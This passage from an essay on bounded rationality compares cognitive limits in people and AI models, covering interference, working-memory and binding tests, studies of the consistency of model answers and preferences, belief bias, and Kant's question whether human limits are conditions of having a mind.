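| 5 percentage points | 90 − 5 = 85 | 96 − 15 = 81 |

The slow method is better only when the extra time matters little, so a faster computer might use a different method from a slower one, even for the same letters.

Bounded optimality is a standard for both people and AGIs, since both have to think with particular hardware, but neither evolution nor training is sure to produce an agent that meets it. Some human errors may result from efficient shortcuts, and others may just be flaws. The two are easy to confuse, because a researcher can excuse almost any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much time or computation.

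Russell and Subramanian's definition allows for shortcuts that work well in some environments and badly in others. But Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, thinks that hardly anyone's preferences fit a utility function, which would be a deeper problem because the formula would have nothing to maximise. The woman who couldn't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album would have trouble giving a single value to half an hour of thought about them. The objection is strong for a whole human life, but weaker for a task like sorting mail, where everyone agrees on what counts as success.

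### Why people do few things at once

We could excuse any error by blaming limited resources, so we need independent evidence of what the limits on thinking are and why they exist. One familiar limit is that thinking hard about one thing interferes with thinking hard about another. People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't do a sum while planning a shopping list.

Psychologists used to compare people's limited ability to do several mental tasks at once to a computer with a single processor. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen found the comparison unconvincing because it seemed odd that a brain with billions of neurons couldn't do two two-digit sums at once. The same brain combines hundreds of visual features at a time to recognise an object.

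Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, argue that the limit comes from sharing. A *representation* is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a colour or a word. When two tasks use the same representation, they can interfere with each other. Suppose someone sees the word "green" in red ink:

1. She already knows how to name the colour of the ink and how to read the word aloud.
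2. She now learns to point to a matching word on a chart. The quickest way is to reuse the representation of words that she has for reading, and link it to her hand.
3. She tries to name the colour and point to the word at the same time. To point, she has to activate her representation of the word.
4. That representation still has its link to speech, so it pushes her to say "green" when she should say "red".

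She could have avoided the problem by learning a separate representation of words for pointing, but that would have taken longer. Musslick and Cohen think that brains usually share representations between tasks at first, then prevent confusion by doing one task at a time. On this account, the limit comes from learning quickly rather than from a shortage of neurons. Long practice at doing two tasks together can reduce the interference, and in some experiments it removed the delay completely. Musslick and Cohen suggest that practice gradually separates the representations.

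#### The same trade-off in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks also show this interference. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, trained small networks on nine tasks, one at a time. Each task linked five input features to one of three groups of outputs. They varied how many input features tasks with different outputs shared, from zero to five, and trained 100 networks at each of the six levels. Then they had the networks do two tasks at once. The more features the tasks shared, the more similar their representations became, and the worse the networks did at both tasks together.

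For a simplified network, they also worked out how the time needed for learning depends on the number of tasks that the network can do at once:

*t*² ∝ *Q*/*M*.

Here *t* is the training time, *Q* is the largest number of tasks the network can do at once, and *M* is the number of separate kinds of input and output. If *M* stays the same, a network that can do four tasks at once takes twice as long (√4 = 2) to train as a network that can do only one.

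Adding neurons doesn't solve the problem. In earlier simulations and mathematical work, even a little sharing could greatly reduce the number of tasks a network can do at the same time, and the network's size made very little difference. *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* therefore treats the trade-off as inherent to networks.

An AGI could avoid the trade-off between learning quickly and doing two tasks at once. Engineers could train a network that shares its representations between tasks, then run two copies of it. One copy could name colours while the other pointed to words, and neither would interfere with the other. This would require extra hardware, whereas a person has to learn a second representation through practice. The trade-off may therefore hold for every single network without limiting an agent made up of many.

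Sharing may also explain why people are so easy to distract. Musslick and Cohen describe simulations in which activating one task strongly makes a network better at ignoring distractions but slower to switch to another task. The best level of activation was lower when tasks changed more often. Similarly, a parent cooking dinner while looking after a toddler would do better to concentrate less than fully on the recipe, so that she can switch quickly to the child.

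#### Holding several things in mind

Musslick and Cohen extend this account to working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind and use them. They describe a model in which separate groups of units represent different items that a person sees. These groups connect randomly to a second network, which keeps their activity going after the items disappear from view. The random connections let the second network store anything, but different items share some of its units and interfere with each other. As a result, the model can hold only a few items at once, even though it has no built-in number of slots.

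Overlap also makes it harder to keep track of which feature belongs to which object. Suppose someone glances at a red car and a grey house. If the same neurons represent colour for both objects, their activity shows that something is red and something is grey, but not which object is which colour. Psychologists call this the *binding problem*. People can solve it by attending to one object at a time. For very familiar things, such as a friend's face, the brain may have a separate representation of the whole combination of features.

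A system with limited resources couldn't have a separate unit for every combination of features it might encounter. If objects had five features with ten possible values each, it would need 10⁵, or 100,000, units. A system that shared units across combinations would need 50, one for each value.

This explains well why a flexible network would have some limit, but not why the limit would be about four items. It also doesn't cover every kind of memory. An ordinary computer stores each item at its own address, so it can keep a million phone numbers without mixing them up. Whether an AGI had a limit like ours would depend on how its designers combined the two kinds of storage.

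### Memory and binding tests on AI models

The whole text of a conversation stays available to a language model, up to some maximum length, so nothing in it fades. But the model processes the text using overlapping representations, which can interfere with one another. Giving language models psychologists' memory tests can therefore help to separate interference from forgetting.

In the *N-back* task, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. In the series T, K, T, the last letter is a match if *N* is 2. People get worse as *N* increases. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an early experiment in which ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo, had a limit very similar to the human one. Rewording the instructions didn't remove the limit.

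Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the task to 15 language models. Each model saw a short instruction and three solved examples, followed by series of 24 letters each. Gong scored the answers with *d′*, which is 0 for guessing and rises as the model better distinguishes matches from non-matches.

| *N* | Median *d′* of the 15 models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 |
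| 4 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.52 |

The models also made the same kind of mistake as people. Some of the letters were *lures*, which matched an earlier letter, but not the one *N* places back. When *N* was 2, the models wrongly answered "match" to 79 per cent of the lures that were off by one place, but to 4 per cent of other non-matches.

The largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and all of them had to answer immediately. Stronger systems that can write notes before answering might do much better, as a person would with pencil and paper.

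#### Old items and new ones

People who have changed a password often type the old one. Psychologists call this *proactive interference*, in which earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. Wang and Sun tested language models for it in *Unable to Forget* (2025). According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), they gave each model a stream of labels and values in which later values replaced earlier ones, then asked for the latest. A stream might give a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 135, then 128. When the models were wrong, they tended to give values that newer ones had replaced, even though the correct answer was well within the text they could use.

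Models also fail to follow some instructions when given too many at once. *Instruction Capacity* reports that the best of 20 models followed only 68 per cent of its instructions when given 500. That is still about 340 instructions, more than anyone could keep in mind. The models have a limit on how much they can handle at once, but it is much higher than the human limit.

#### Finding a green T

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, have trouble with binding, which means keeping track of which features belong to which object. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), every model found the target every time when a single feature such as colour set it apart, however many other objects were in the picture. When the target was a combination of features, such as a green T among red Ts and green Ls, the models were right about 90 per cent of the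 time with five objects and did much worse as the number increased. People also find it harder to search for a combination, and usually take longer with each extra object because they check the objects one by one.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause inside the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They measured how similar its representations of different coloured shapes were and compared the results with two ideal patterns, one in which objects that share a colour or shape have partly overlapping representations, and one in which every combination of colour and shape has a separate representation. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the overlapping pattern and 0.63 with the separate one. During a search, most of the model's attention went to objects that shared one feature with the target, as the interference explanation predicts.

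Haputhanthri and colleagues also studied Molmo, a model trained to write down the coordinates of each object before giving a count. As Molmo wrote, its internal attention moved from one object to the next, although nobody had trained the attention to do this. When they replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, Molmo became more likely to write the other object's coordinates, so the attention was guiding the coordinates. They report that training other models to point in this way eliminated those models' binding errors. Pointing takes extra time because the model has to write something for every object, much as people take longer to search a crowded picture.

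### Similar failures with different causes

These results don't by themselves show that models and people share a limit, because the same failure can have different causes. People might do badly at the N-back task because they forget letters, but a language model has every letter in its context, so its errors may have a different cause.

Gong's experiments address half of this problem by looking for the cause inside the models. A model might fail because it looked in the wrong place, or because it found the right letter but mixed it up with others. Language models use components called attention heads to look back through a text, and Gong identified the heads that mattered most for the task. When a model missed a true match, these heads had usually found the right letter. They had attended elsewhere in only 16 per cent of the misses when *N* was 2, and in 7 or 8 per cent when it was 3 or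 4.

When a model mistook a lure for a match, by contrast, the heads were usually attending to the lure, because they search for the same letter wherever it appears. The model's internal activity still contained the information needed to avoid the mistake. When *N* was 2, a simple classifier reading that activity could tell a true match from a lure almost every time. Given the same pairs, the model's own answers ranked them correctly only 63 per cent of the time.

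Gong then changed what happened inside the models. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised *d′* by a median of at most 0.05. Partly erasing the identities of all the earlier letters except the right one raised it by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. This erasure raised the largest model's score for *N* = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than its normal score for *N* = 2. It isn't a practical remedy, because Gong had to know which letter was the right one, but it is strong evidence that interference was the cause.

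Many psychologists also attribute human mistakes on this task to interference, so the causes may be broadly similar in people and models. Models learn some human habits of reasoning from text, but they probably didn't pick up this limit by imitating people, because ordinary writing contains very little about how many letters its author could keep in mind. Brains and language models more likely have similar trouble because both use overlapping representations.

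Memory limits can differ between people and models. In *M³Eval* (2026), people and vision-language models did an N-back task with videos, judging whether a scene or action matched the one *N* items earlier. People got worse as *N* increased. The models didn't, but they got much worse as the number of different scenes or actions increased. *M³Eval* suggests that people keep recent items in mind and gradually forget older ones, while the models keep everything about equally accessible and struggle to ignore what is irrelevant.

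Gong's models did get worse as *N* increased, so this part of the human pattern appears in some artificial systems but not others, and can't be something every reasoner must have. Interference is a better candidate for a limit that many reasoners share, but the remedies differ. People can't stop old passwords from coming to mind, whereas an engineer could have a machine delete a value as soon as a new one replaces it.

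## How consistent present AI systems are, and what they take over from people

Philosophers have often treated consistency as a universal constraint. It is easy to test in language models, because a researcher can ask a model the same question in several ways, each time in a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. A person would remember the first question and could repeat the answer.

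### The same question in other words

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four variants of each. One question gives a model two premises, that if it is raining then the ground is wet and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Its variants are:

- *Contrapositive.* The first premise becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
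- *Double negation.* The model has to say whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- *Negation flip.* The question becomes "Is the ground not wet?", so the right answer changes from yes to no.
- *Passive voice.* The question becomes "Is the ground made wet?"

A model counted as consistent on a question only if it got the original and all four variants right.

| Model | Original right | All five versions right |
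|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

A model that got all five versions wrong in matching ways would also fail this test, although its answers would be consistent. Such cases explain very little of GPT-5.4-mini's score. It failed 39.7 per cent of the sets but got only 1.1 per cent of the original questions wrong, so in at least 38.6 per cent of the sets it answered the original correctly but gave an inconsistent answer to another version.

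Changes to the logic caused more errors than changes to the grammar. GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the variant right 98.7 per cent of the time for the passive voice, but 84.6 per cent for double negation and 72.4 per cent for the contrapositive. The larger GPT-5.4 was consistent on only half of the questions with several negations, such as one that used three "nots" to ask whether cats are mammals. Many people would need to work that out on paper. Gu and Chen think that negation is much harder for language models than for people, but they didn't test people.

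Yes-or-no questions may make negation look easier than it is. Someone who names Paris when asked for a city in France should give a different answer when asked for a city that isn't in France. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that when models had answered the original question correctly, they changed their answer for the negated version in only 28.9 to 62.6 per cent of cases, when they should have changed it every time. Models were more likely to repeat an answer if it was also their most common reply to negated questions, so habit may have influenced them more than the word "not" did.

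Wording also affects answers to questions about facts and mathematics. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of questions. In the worst cases, models gave conflicting answers to 47 per cent of the sets of paraphrases, and answered 23 per cent of the questions correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, but here they always chose the most probable one, so chance didn't cause the differences. Models that failed on one wording had often succeeded on another so, like Cherniak's Smith with his match, they had the knowledge but didn't use it every time.

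### Forecasts that don't add up

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another. The researchers asked eight models about events in the summer of 2024, with questions taken from prediction markets or based on news articles, and checked the answers against ten rules. The models are now old, but the method is still useful. The table shows the results on four of the rules for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

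| Rule | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities that something will and won't happen add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A | 27% | 18% |
| The probability of A, times that of B given A, equals that of A and B together | 41% | 66% |

Paleka and colleagues didn't count every small discrepancy as a failure. They calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning from the forecaster, which turns the Dutch book into a measure of how inconsistent it is. If a forecaster gives a probability *p* that something will happen and *q* that it won't, its score is

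−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

An error of a given size counts more when the forecaster claims to be nearly certain. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 instead of 1 and score about 0.01, which was the threshold for failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.1, but they score about 0.057.

Consistency is only loosely related to accuracy. Models that did better on the last rule in the table also made more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 for market questions and 0.71 for news questions. For the first rule, the correlation was 0.60 for market questions but −0.36 for news questions. A forecaster that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass the first two rules, but its forecasts would be useless.

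Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair inconsistent forecasts. Their program asked gpt-4o-mini a question and its negation, then adjusted the two answers towards probabilities that added up to 1. This made the model more consistent on that rule, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules. That is unsurprising, because a forecaster can adjust 0.5 and 0.6 to add up to 1 without learning anything about the event.

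### Choices between outcomes

Preferences seem to fit together much better. *Utility Engineering* tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to choose one. Mazeika and his co-authors put each pair in both orders and combined the answers, then gave every outcome *x* an average utility *μ*ₓ and a variance *σ*ₓ². In their statistical model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

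Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the area under the normal curve to the left of a number. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled groups of three outcomes. Random choices would be circular 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models also named the outcome with the highest utility in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

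Critics doubt that these choices reveal stable values. One complaint is that some models tend to choose whichever option comes first. Such a model looks indifferent when the results from both orders are combined. That reading is reasonable if the model has no preference, but it could also hide that the model is barely responding to the outcomes.

Another complaint is that the results depend on how the question is worded. *Utility Engineering* claims that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reran a version of the experiment got a ratio of about 6 to 1, which fell to 1.7 to 1 when he reworded the question to state that the people not chosen would die. A member of the project replied that the new wording describes a different situation, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell,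 2025) similarly argues that survey-style tests of models' cultural values often omit checks on whether the results depend on the test's design.

#### Whether the preferences do anything

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the basic result with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that hadn't been used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. For a competition, a model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, a translation or a report on a technical failure. Its prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Three other language models judged the writing without seeing the promise.

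| Comparison | How often the first piece won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model preferred, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome, against no promised outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The second shows that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it. The third shows that the text about the sponsor could affect the writing. The preferences therefore seem unlikely to motivate the models the way people's goals motivate them. But a conscientious translator might do equally good work whichever charity benefited, so the experiment doesn't show that the preferences have no influence on anything.

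#### Asking for prices

A model's choices can be consistent even when the dollar amounts it estimates are not. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $200 for one hotel room and $260 for another, and both rooms cost $150. It should also estimate that the second room could cost $60 more before the traveller stopped preferring it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, then looked for the set of values that best fit all the averages.

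No set of values fitted any model's answers completely. The typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. Newer models were among the better ones for hotels, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still had errors of about 20 per cent. In 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers. The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the inconsistency is in their judgements about a person and may not extend to any preferences of their own.

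People, too, are consistent in some ways and inconsistent in others. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that people rarely have grossly circular preferences once researchers allow for random variation in their answers. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how people can choose one thing over another yet rate the second higher on a numerical scale. Ford and colleagues collected no human data, and they suggest giving people the same test to find out whether models are more inconsistent than the people they stand in for.

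### Working despite contradictions

A model can solve problems without being consistent across every wording. GPT-5.4-mini answered nearly all the original questions correctly, yet contradicted itself in about two out of five sets of questions. Inconsistency alone is a poor reason to think that language models have no beliefs, because by that standard Lewis and everyone else would have none either. Models may still lack beliefs, in which case their contradictions would not be evidence about reasoners.

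These tests provide much less evidence about minimal consistency, which requires an agent to fix only some of its inconsistencies. The models gave their answers separately and were never shown the conflicting ones together, much as Lewis never put all his beliefs about Nassau Street together. A better test would show a model two of its own conflicting answers and ask it to reconsider. The tester would have to avoid hinting at which answer was right, since otherwise a model could pass just by agreeing with the tester.

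### Random and systematic mistakes

An agent's errors can be the same every time or vary between attempts. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12, while another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first model's error is all *bias*, the squared distance between its average answer and the right one. The second model's error is all *variance*, the spread of its answers around their average.

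*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of models' errors came from variance, meaning random differences between attempts. The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The random share was larger on questions that took more reasoning. It was also much larger in long attempts than in short attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. This suggests that the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

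Making the Qwen3 models larger reduced the random share of error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. The random share can rise even when systematic error (bias) and random error (variance) both fall. For example, if a small model has a bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has a bias of 1 and a variance of 3, the random share rises from 40 to 75 per cent.

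Random errors are easier to correct when an agent can try again. Averaging the probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini divided the variance by about the number of attempts, so four attempts left about a quarter of it. Averaging doesn't remove bias, and it can't undo an action such as deleting the wrong file.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems' failures on complex tasks to be mostly inconsistent. Their results make this plausible for some tasks, but more reasoning can also produce systematic errors. When Gu and Chen switched GPT-5.4 to its high-effort reasoning setting, its score on piled-up negations rose from 50 to 94 per cent, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92 to 20 per cent. At high effort, it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions. Averaging would not remove such a regular error.

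### Believable conclusions

One systematic error is very familiar from people. Consider two arguments:

- All dogs are animals. Some animals bark. Therefore some dogs bark.
- All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales can walk.

The first argument is invalid, because its premises could be true even if seals were the only animals that bark. The second is valid, because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. People tend to accept arguments like the first and reject arguments like the second, because whether they believe the conclusion influences their judgment. Psychologists call this *belief bias*.

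*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared models with people on arguments like these and on two other kinds of problem. One was the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the cards show A, K, 4 and 7. The right choice is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult and the cards show beer, cola, an adult's age and a child's age. Both people and models reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the correct inference.

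Those models are now historical, but later ones also show belief bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), most of the models tested judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. Belief bias therefore doesn't require a human brain, but this result alone doesn't show that every reasoner would have it, because the models learned from people who do.

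#### How a model could pick up the bias

Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. They adjust the model's parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. Few writers conclude that whales can walk, whatever argument they have just read. A model that assigns this conclusion a low probability therefore predicts human text better, and training reinforces the same bias that people have.

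Developers then often train the model to give answers that human raters prefer. A rater with belief bias might mark down a valid argument because its conclusion is absurd. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), which introduces a set of Japanese arguments whose conclusions conflict with common beliefs, suggests that this kind of training may reinforce the bias. Raters could also pass on to the model their sensitivity to wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although these mean the same thing.

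But belief bias could also arise without being copied from people. A surprising conclusion is often a sign that a premise is false or that the reasoning contains a mistake, as with the cook whose beliefs implied that her cake was done. A reasoner without time to check every step therefore has good reason to distrust absurd conclusions. It would make mistakes by doing so only when asked whether a conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether the conclusion is true. The results of existing tests of belief bias are consistent with both explanations.

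Copying better explains how models value delayed rewards. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o discounted future money much as people do, steeply at first and then more gradually, and that this pattern fitted larger models better. Someone who discounts this way might prefer $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, but $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in a year, and would then change their mind as the year passed. A language model has no living expenses or retirement to plan for, so it has no obvious reason of its own to be impatient. Models' preferences also become more alike as the models become more capable. *Utility Engineering* hypothesizes that overlapping training text causes this, but didn't vary the text to test it.

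#### Faults that no writer had

A model can become inconsistent even if everyone it learned from was consistent. Suppose half the websites about a village date its church to 1340 and the other half to 1430. Each writer gives only one date, but a model that predicts both groups well has to be able to produce either. It might then answer 1340 to a question worded like the first group's pages and 1430 to one worded like the second's. This inconsistency would come from training one model to imitate many people, and it could explain some of the conflicting answers that models give to paraphrased questions.

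*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) provides evidence that unfamiliar questions aren't the reason models are inconsistent. It compared sentences from the models' training data with newer sentences that the models hadn't seen. The models' answers to different versions of a sentence were no more consistent when the sentence came from the training data. For all but one model, the average correlation between the answers was below 0.2. The comparison doesn't show whether the inconsistency comes from the human origin of the text.

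GPT-5.4's habit of answering "cannot be determined" looks more like a product of its training method than something it took over from people. The habit became much stronger when the model reasoned more, whereas thinking harder doesn't normally make people unable to tell what "all" implies. Gu and Chen suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, might be responsible, but they leave the question open.

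### A program that learned without people

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned by playing millions of games against itself. It became stronger than any human player without studying human games, so any weaknesses it had could not have come from them.

Programs that learn from self-play are inconsistent too. In a test published in 2022, Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues added one or two stones to Go positions without changing which move was right. Strong programs could then choose moves that even a beginner would recognise as bad. So human data is not needed to make a program inconsistent. A more likely cause is that a finite network generalises imperfectly from the positions it was trained on.

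AlphaZero is weaker evidence about belief bias, because it has no beliefs about dogs or whales that could interfere with its logic. Go's rules also determine who has won, so a program can learn which of its moves were mistakes without human feedback. Most questions that an AGI would have to answer have no rules that settle whether an answer is right.

### Changing the training data

Researchers could find out where belief bias comes from by training the same kind of model from scratch on different texts:

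1. The first model reads ordinary human writing.
2. The second reads computer-generated text about an invented world. The text contains many facts and many arguments, always classifies the arguments correctly, and makes believable conclusions equally common in valid and invalid ones.
3. The third reads the same text as the second, except that it wrongly classifies many invalid arguments as valid when their conclusions are unbelievable.

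Each model would then judge new arguments about the world described in its training text. If the first model had belief bias, the second had none and the third had the reverse bias, this would be strong evidence that models copy the bias from their text. An AGI trained on different material could then lack it. If the second model also had the bias, learning facts and logic together would be enough to produce it, and an AGI that had never read a human sentence might still find it hard to recognize a valid argument when its conclusion was absurd. Testing the first model again after training it on human ratings would show how much the ratings added to the bias.

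The same models could also answer paraphrased questions. If the second model contradicted itself as often as the first, human mistakes and disagreements would not be needed to explain the contradictions, because its training text would contain neither. Results from small models would be only a first step, since a small model might show no belief bias because it had learned too little about its invented world to rate any conclusion as implausible.

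## Whether some human limits are conditions of having a mind

Retraining a model on different text could show that a human bias is contingent. But some philosophers think a limit can look like an accident of human biology and still be a condition of having a mind, so that anything without it would not be thinking at all. Immanuel Kant raised a version of this question in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). He tried to separate what belongs to every thinker of a certain kind from what may belong only to humans, and he admitted that he could not answer part of the question.

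### Space, time and other thinkers

Kant thought that knowledge of objects requires two abilities. *Sensibility* is the ability to receive impressions from objects, and *understanding* is the ability to think about those objects with concepts. When someone watches a ball break a window, she sees the ball and the glass through sensibility, and judges through understanding that the ball caused the glass to break.

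Each ability has a form, which the thinker brings to experience and doesn't learn from it. The forms of human sensibility are space and time. The forms of understanding are twelve basic concepts, the *categories*, which include cause, unity and existence. A god who created objects simply by thinking of them would need neither. Kant's claims are about thinkers who have to receive something before they can know anything, and he calls these thinkers finite. (The word has nothing to do with how much memory they have.)

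Kant was careful to limit his claims about space and time to humans. At A27/B43 (the page numbers in the first and second editions), he wrote that "we cannot judge at all" whether other thinking beings share these forms. At B72 he added that perhaps all finite thinkers must share them, "though we cannot decide this".

According to Gomes, Moore and Stephenson, in *On the Necessity of the Categories*, Kant claimed only that we can't know whether thinkers without space and time are possible, though readers often take him to mean that they are. The idea of such a thinker plainly contains no contradiction, but Kant was asking whether one is *really* possible, which requires more than the absence of contradiction. He illustrated the difference with a figure enclosed by two straight lines. He thought the description was free of contradiction, but that space doesn't allow such a figure.

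It is hard to know whether a being could sense things in a quite different way from ours. We can't find out by using our own senses. Analyzing the concept of sensibility doesn't help either, because the concept implies only that a being receives impressions, not what form they take.

We could use a language model to settle Kant's question only if we knew that it was a thinker and that it didn't organise what it had read in space. A model that takes only text receives symbols in a certain order, which is a little like time, but nothing that looks like space. Even if the model thinks, this doesn't show that a finite thinker can exist without space, because the format of incoming signals doesn't determine how a thinker experiences objects, or whether it experiences them at all. The human optic nerve carries only pulses, and people still see objects in space.

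### Whether other thinkers would share our concepts

Kant wrote that the categories apply to anything a finite thinker could sense, "whether the latter be similar to our own or not". As Gomes and colleagues point out, this implies only that *we* could use the categories to think about whatever such a being sensed, not that every finite thinker must use them. The being might think about the same objects with other concepts, much as one map shows a mountain with contour lines and another with shading.

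That leaves two ways to read Kant. He may have thought we can know that all finite thinkers share our categories, or he may have thought this as undecidable as the question about space and time. One passage seems to favour the second reading. In it, Kant says we can give no further reason why we have exactly these categories, just as we can give none for having space and time. But he may have meant there is no further reason why finite thinkers *in general* have these categories.

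Both readings also leave something unexplained. On one reading, we can know that every finite thinker has our categories, but it is unclear how. Analysing the idea of a thinker seems unlikely to produce exactly twelve concepts, and Kant's usual account of how we know substantial truths without observation relies on space and time, which may be ours alone. Both sides accept that every finite thinker must bring different impressions together under common concepts, so supporters of the other reading have to explain why we can know this much but not which concepts the thinker uses.

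Perhaps Kant thought that nobody could tell which view was right. Gomes and colleagues argue that he couldn't consistently have claimed to *know* this:

1. Kant treats philosophy as a kind of self-knowledge. He therefore seems committed to the principle that whenever we can know a philosophical truth, we can also know that we can.
2. Suppose he also knew that nobody can tell whether the sharing of categories is knowable.
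3. If it were knowable, then by the principle in step 1 we could tell that it was. Since we can't tell, it isn't knowable.
4. Kant could work this out, so he could tell that it isn't knowable. This contradicts step 2.

He could still have suspected it, or said nothing. A human limit might therefore be universal or contingent even if no one could ever establish which.

In a later article, Gomes and Stephenson, in *On the Practical Necessity of the Categories*, look for an answer in Kant's ethics. They construct this argument from his claims:

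1. Every finite thinker is subject to the moral law.
2. A finite thinker that is subject to the moral law is free.
3. A finite thinker that is free has the concept of freedom.
4. Freedom is a kind of causation, so having the concept of freedom requires having the concept of cause.
5. A thinker with one of the categories has all of them.

Kant denied that evidence could show that we are free. He thought we have to accept that we are free because we are aware of being under moral obligations, so the conclusion would rest on practical grounds too. Gomes and Stephenson consider the case strong unless someone can justify restricting a step to humans. The third step looks like the best candidate for such a restriction, since another being might be free and represent its freedom in a way that we don't.

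The argument is less useful for predicting what an AGI would be like, because before applying it to a machine we would need to know that the machine was subject to the moral law. That is at least as hard to establish as whether the machine has a concept of cause.

### Copying what a mind does

In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, the philosopher Reza Negarestani applies Kant's question to machines by asking whether an AGI should resemble humans or differ from them. Negarestani answers that it should have the same functions but not the same structure of experience. The functions are those an agent needs for knowing and acting, including revising itself, weighing values, making decisions based on knowledge that can improve, and dealing with others by negotiation, persuasion or even threats. The structure is whatever gives human experience its particular shape. For Negarestani,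 besides space and time, it includes how our bodies move, how our nerves work, the grammar of our languages, the accepted methods of our sciences, and our economic and cultural circumstances.

Negarestani describes two ways of being parochial about intelligence. *Hard parochialism* assumes that general intelligence is just a large enough collection of abilities that are common in nature, such as recognising patterns and solving problems. *Soft parochialism* takes human abilities as the model and tries to reproduce them. Negarestani thinks soft parochialism is necessary but not sufficient, because a builder who reproduces human abilities may also reproduce accidental human features. The builder also needs to examine human experience critically to find out which parts of it are particular to humans. He thinks this examination and the engineering should go on side by side.

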